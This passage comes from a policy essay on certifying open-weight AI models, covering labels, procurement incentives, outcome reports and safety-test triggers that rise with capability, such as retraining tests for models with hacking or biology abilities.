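Certifiers were still discussing such questions in November 2026. *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026), from the non-profit Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN), announced a session in Paris with the OSI, Creative Commons and the DPGA's standards team. The session's subjects included data privacy, verification and whether it helps to distinguish open weights from open source AI.

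### The riskiest models need no label

The university and the charity want a label because it could bring them users and money, but the company has much less to gain. According to Mozilla, open-weight models made up eight of the ten that processed the most text in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Models evidently can become popular without qualifying as open source AI, since none of the 16 releases Mozilla examined met the OSI's requirement on training data.

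Stricter safety criteria make this problem worse. A developer that expects to fail a hacking test will not apply, so the certifier's list may consist mostly of models that could never have helped a hacker. The list would be accurate, but a reader could wrongly conclude that certification had made open models in general less dangerous.

A certifier can test published weights without an application from the developer, so AISI could evaluate GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The graded design suits this approach best, since outsiders can complete an annex that the developer didn't request. The testing would probably need public funding, because few developers would pay for a report that might embarrass them. Such a report could warn hospitals and help software makers prepare, but it would come after the release. Testing an unwilling developer's model before release requires a legal duty, such as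 those the EU imposes above its computing threshold.

### What public buyers can change

Governments can make a label more attractive by buying products that have it. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, Kenya joined the alliance in November 2026 and plans to build digital public goods into its systems for identity, payments and data exchange. It will also nominate at least two Kenyan products for recognition. Kenya's plans to use recognised products give developers a reason to apply, though a weaker one than a rule against buying any others would.

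Stinckwich and colleagues recommend outcome reports that cover how many people the service reaches, whether it suits local conditions, what it costs, who maintains it and what harm it has caused. For the health adviser, a ministry could make the next year's funding depend on how the charity handled reports of wrong dosages. Such reports would reveal failures that a test of 600 questions missed.

The incentive is strong for the charity, which may have only one large customer. The company with the very large model may earn too little from public contracts in countries that require the label to justify changing a product it sells worldwide. Since the weights are public, a local supplier that wants to run the model for a ministry could apply instead. It could add filters and have the whole service tested for ordinary mistakes. Public servants would get a safer product, but criminals could still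 use the original weights.

### Criteria that grow with capability

For these three models, requirements that rise with the possible harm might look like this:

| Trigger | What the certifier asks for | Model |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | An accuracy test in the places where people will use it | Crop classifier |
| People may act on its advice about health, money or the law | An independent test in their language, and a check for leaked private data | Health adviser |
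| It approaches or exceeds the best downloadable models in hacking or dangerous biology | A hostile retraining test before release | Very large model |

The people Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed supported versions of this idea. Some from richer countries wanted obligations to depend on how sensitive the use is. Several from developing countries preferred to start with minimum rules, such as a list of prohibited uses, and tighten them as concrete risks appeared. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a crop classifier, whose developer can correct it, but riskier for a very large open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

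One objection is that such criteria burden small teams. Scaling the criteria to each model spares the university tests for abilities its model doesn't have, but the charity still needs 150 hours of nurses' time to test its chatbot, which is far less capable than the leading models. If the certifier scaled its demands by capability alone, the charity could skip this test, leaving its patients at risk. The certifier should keep the requirement and find someone else to pay for it.

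Criteria can also become outdated. Suppose the certifier requires the retraining test for any model as good at hacking as the best closed model of December 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate of the gap still holds, the leading open-weight model will reach that level by about July 2027. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year. By the end of 2027, a small team could therefore face an expensive test for an ability that many people already have on their own computers.

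A trigger tied to the best downloadable model would rise automatically and spare that team. But like a marginal-risk limit, it could let danger build up unchecked. The certifier could therefore add a fixed list of abilities that always require the test, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon, and have specialists review the list every year.

The trigger should depend on test results, not on how far a model is behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the weights had not changed. A rule that covered every model less than 90 days behind would have required the test in November and waived it in December.
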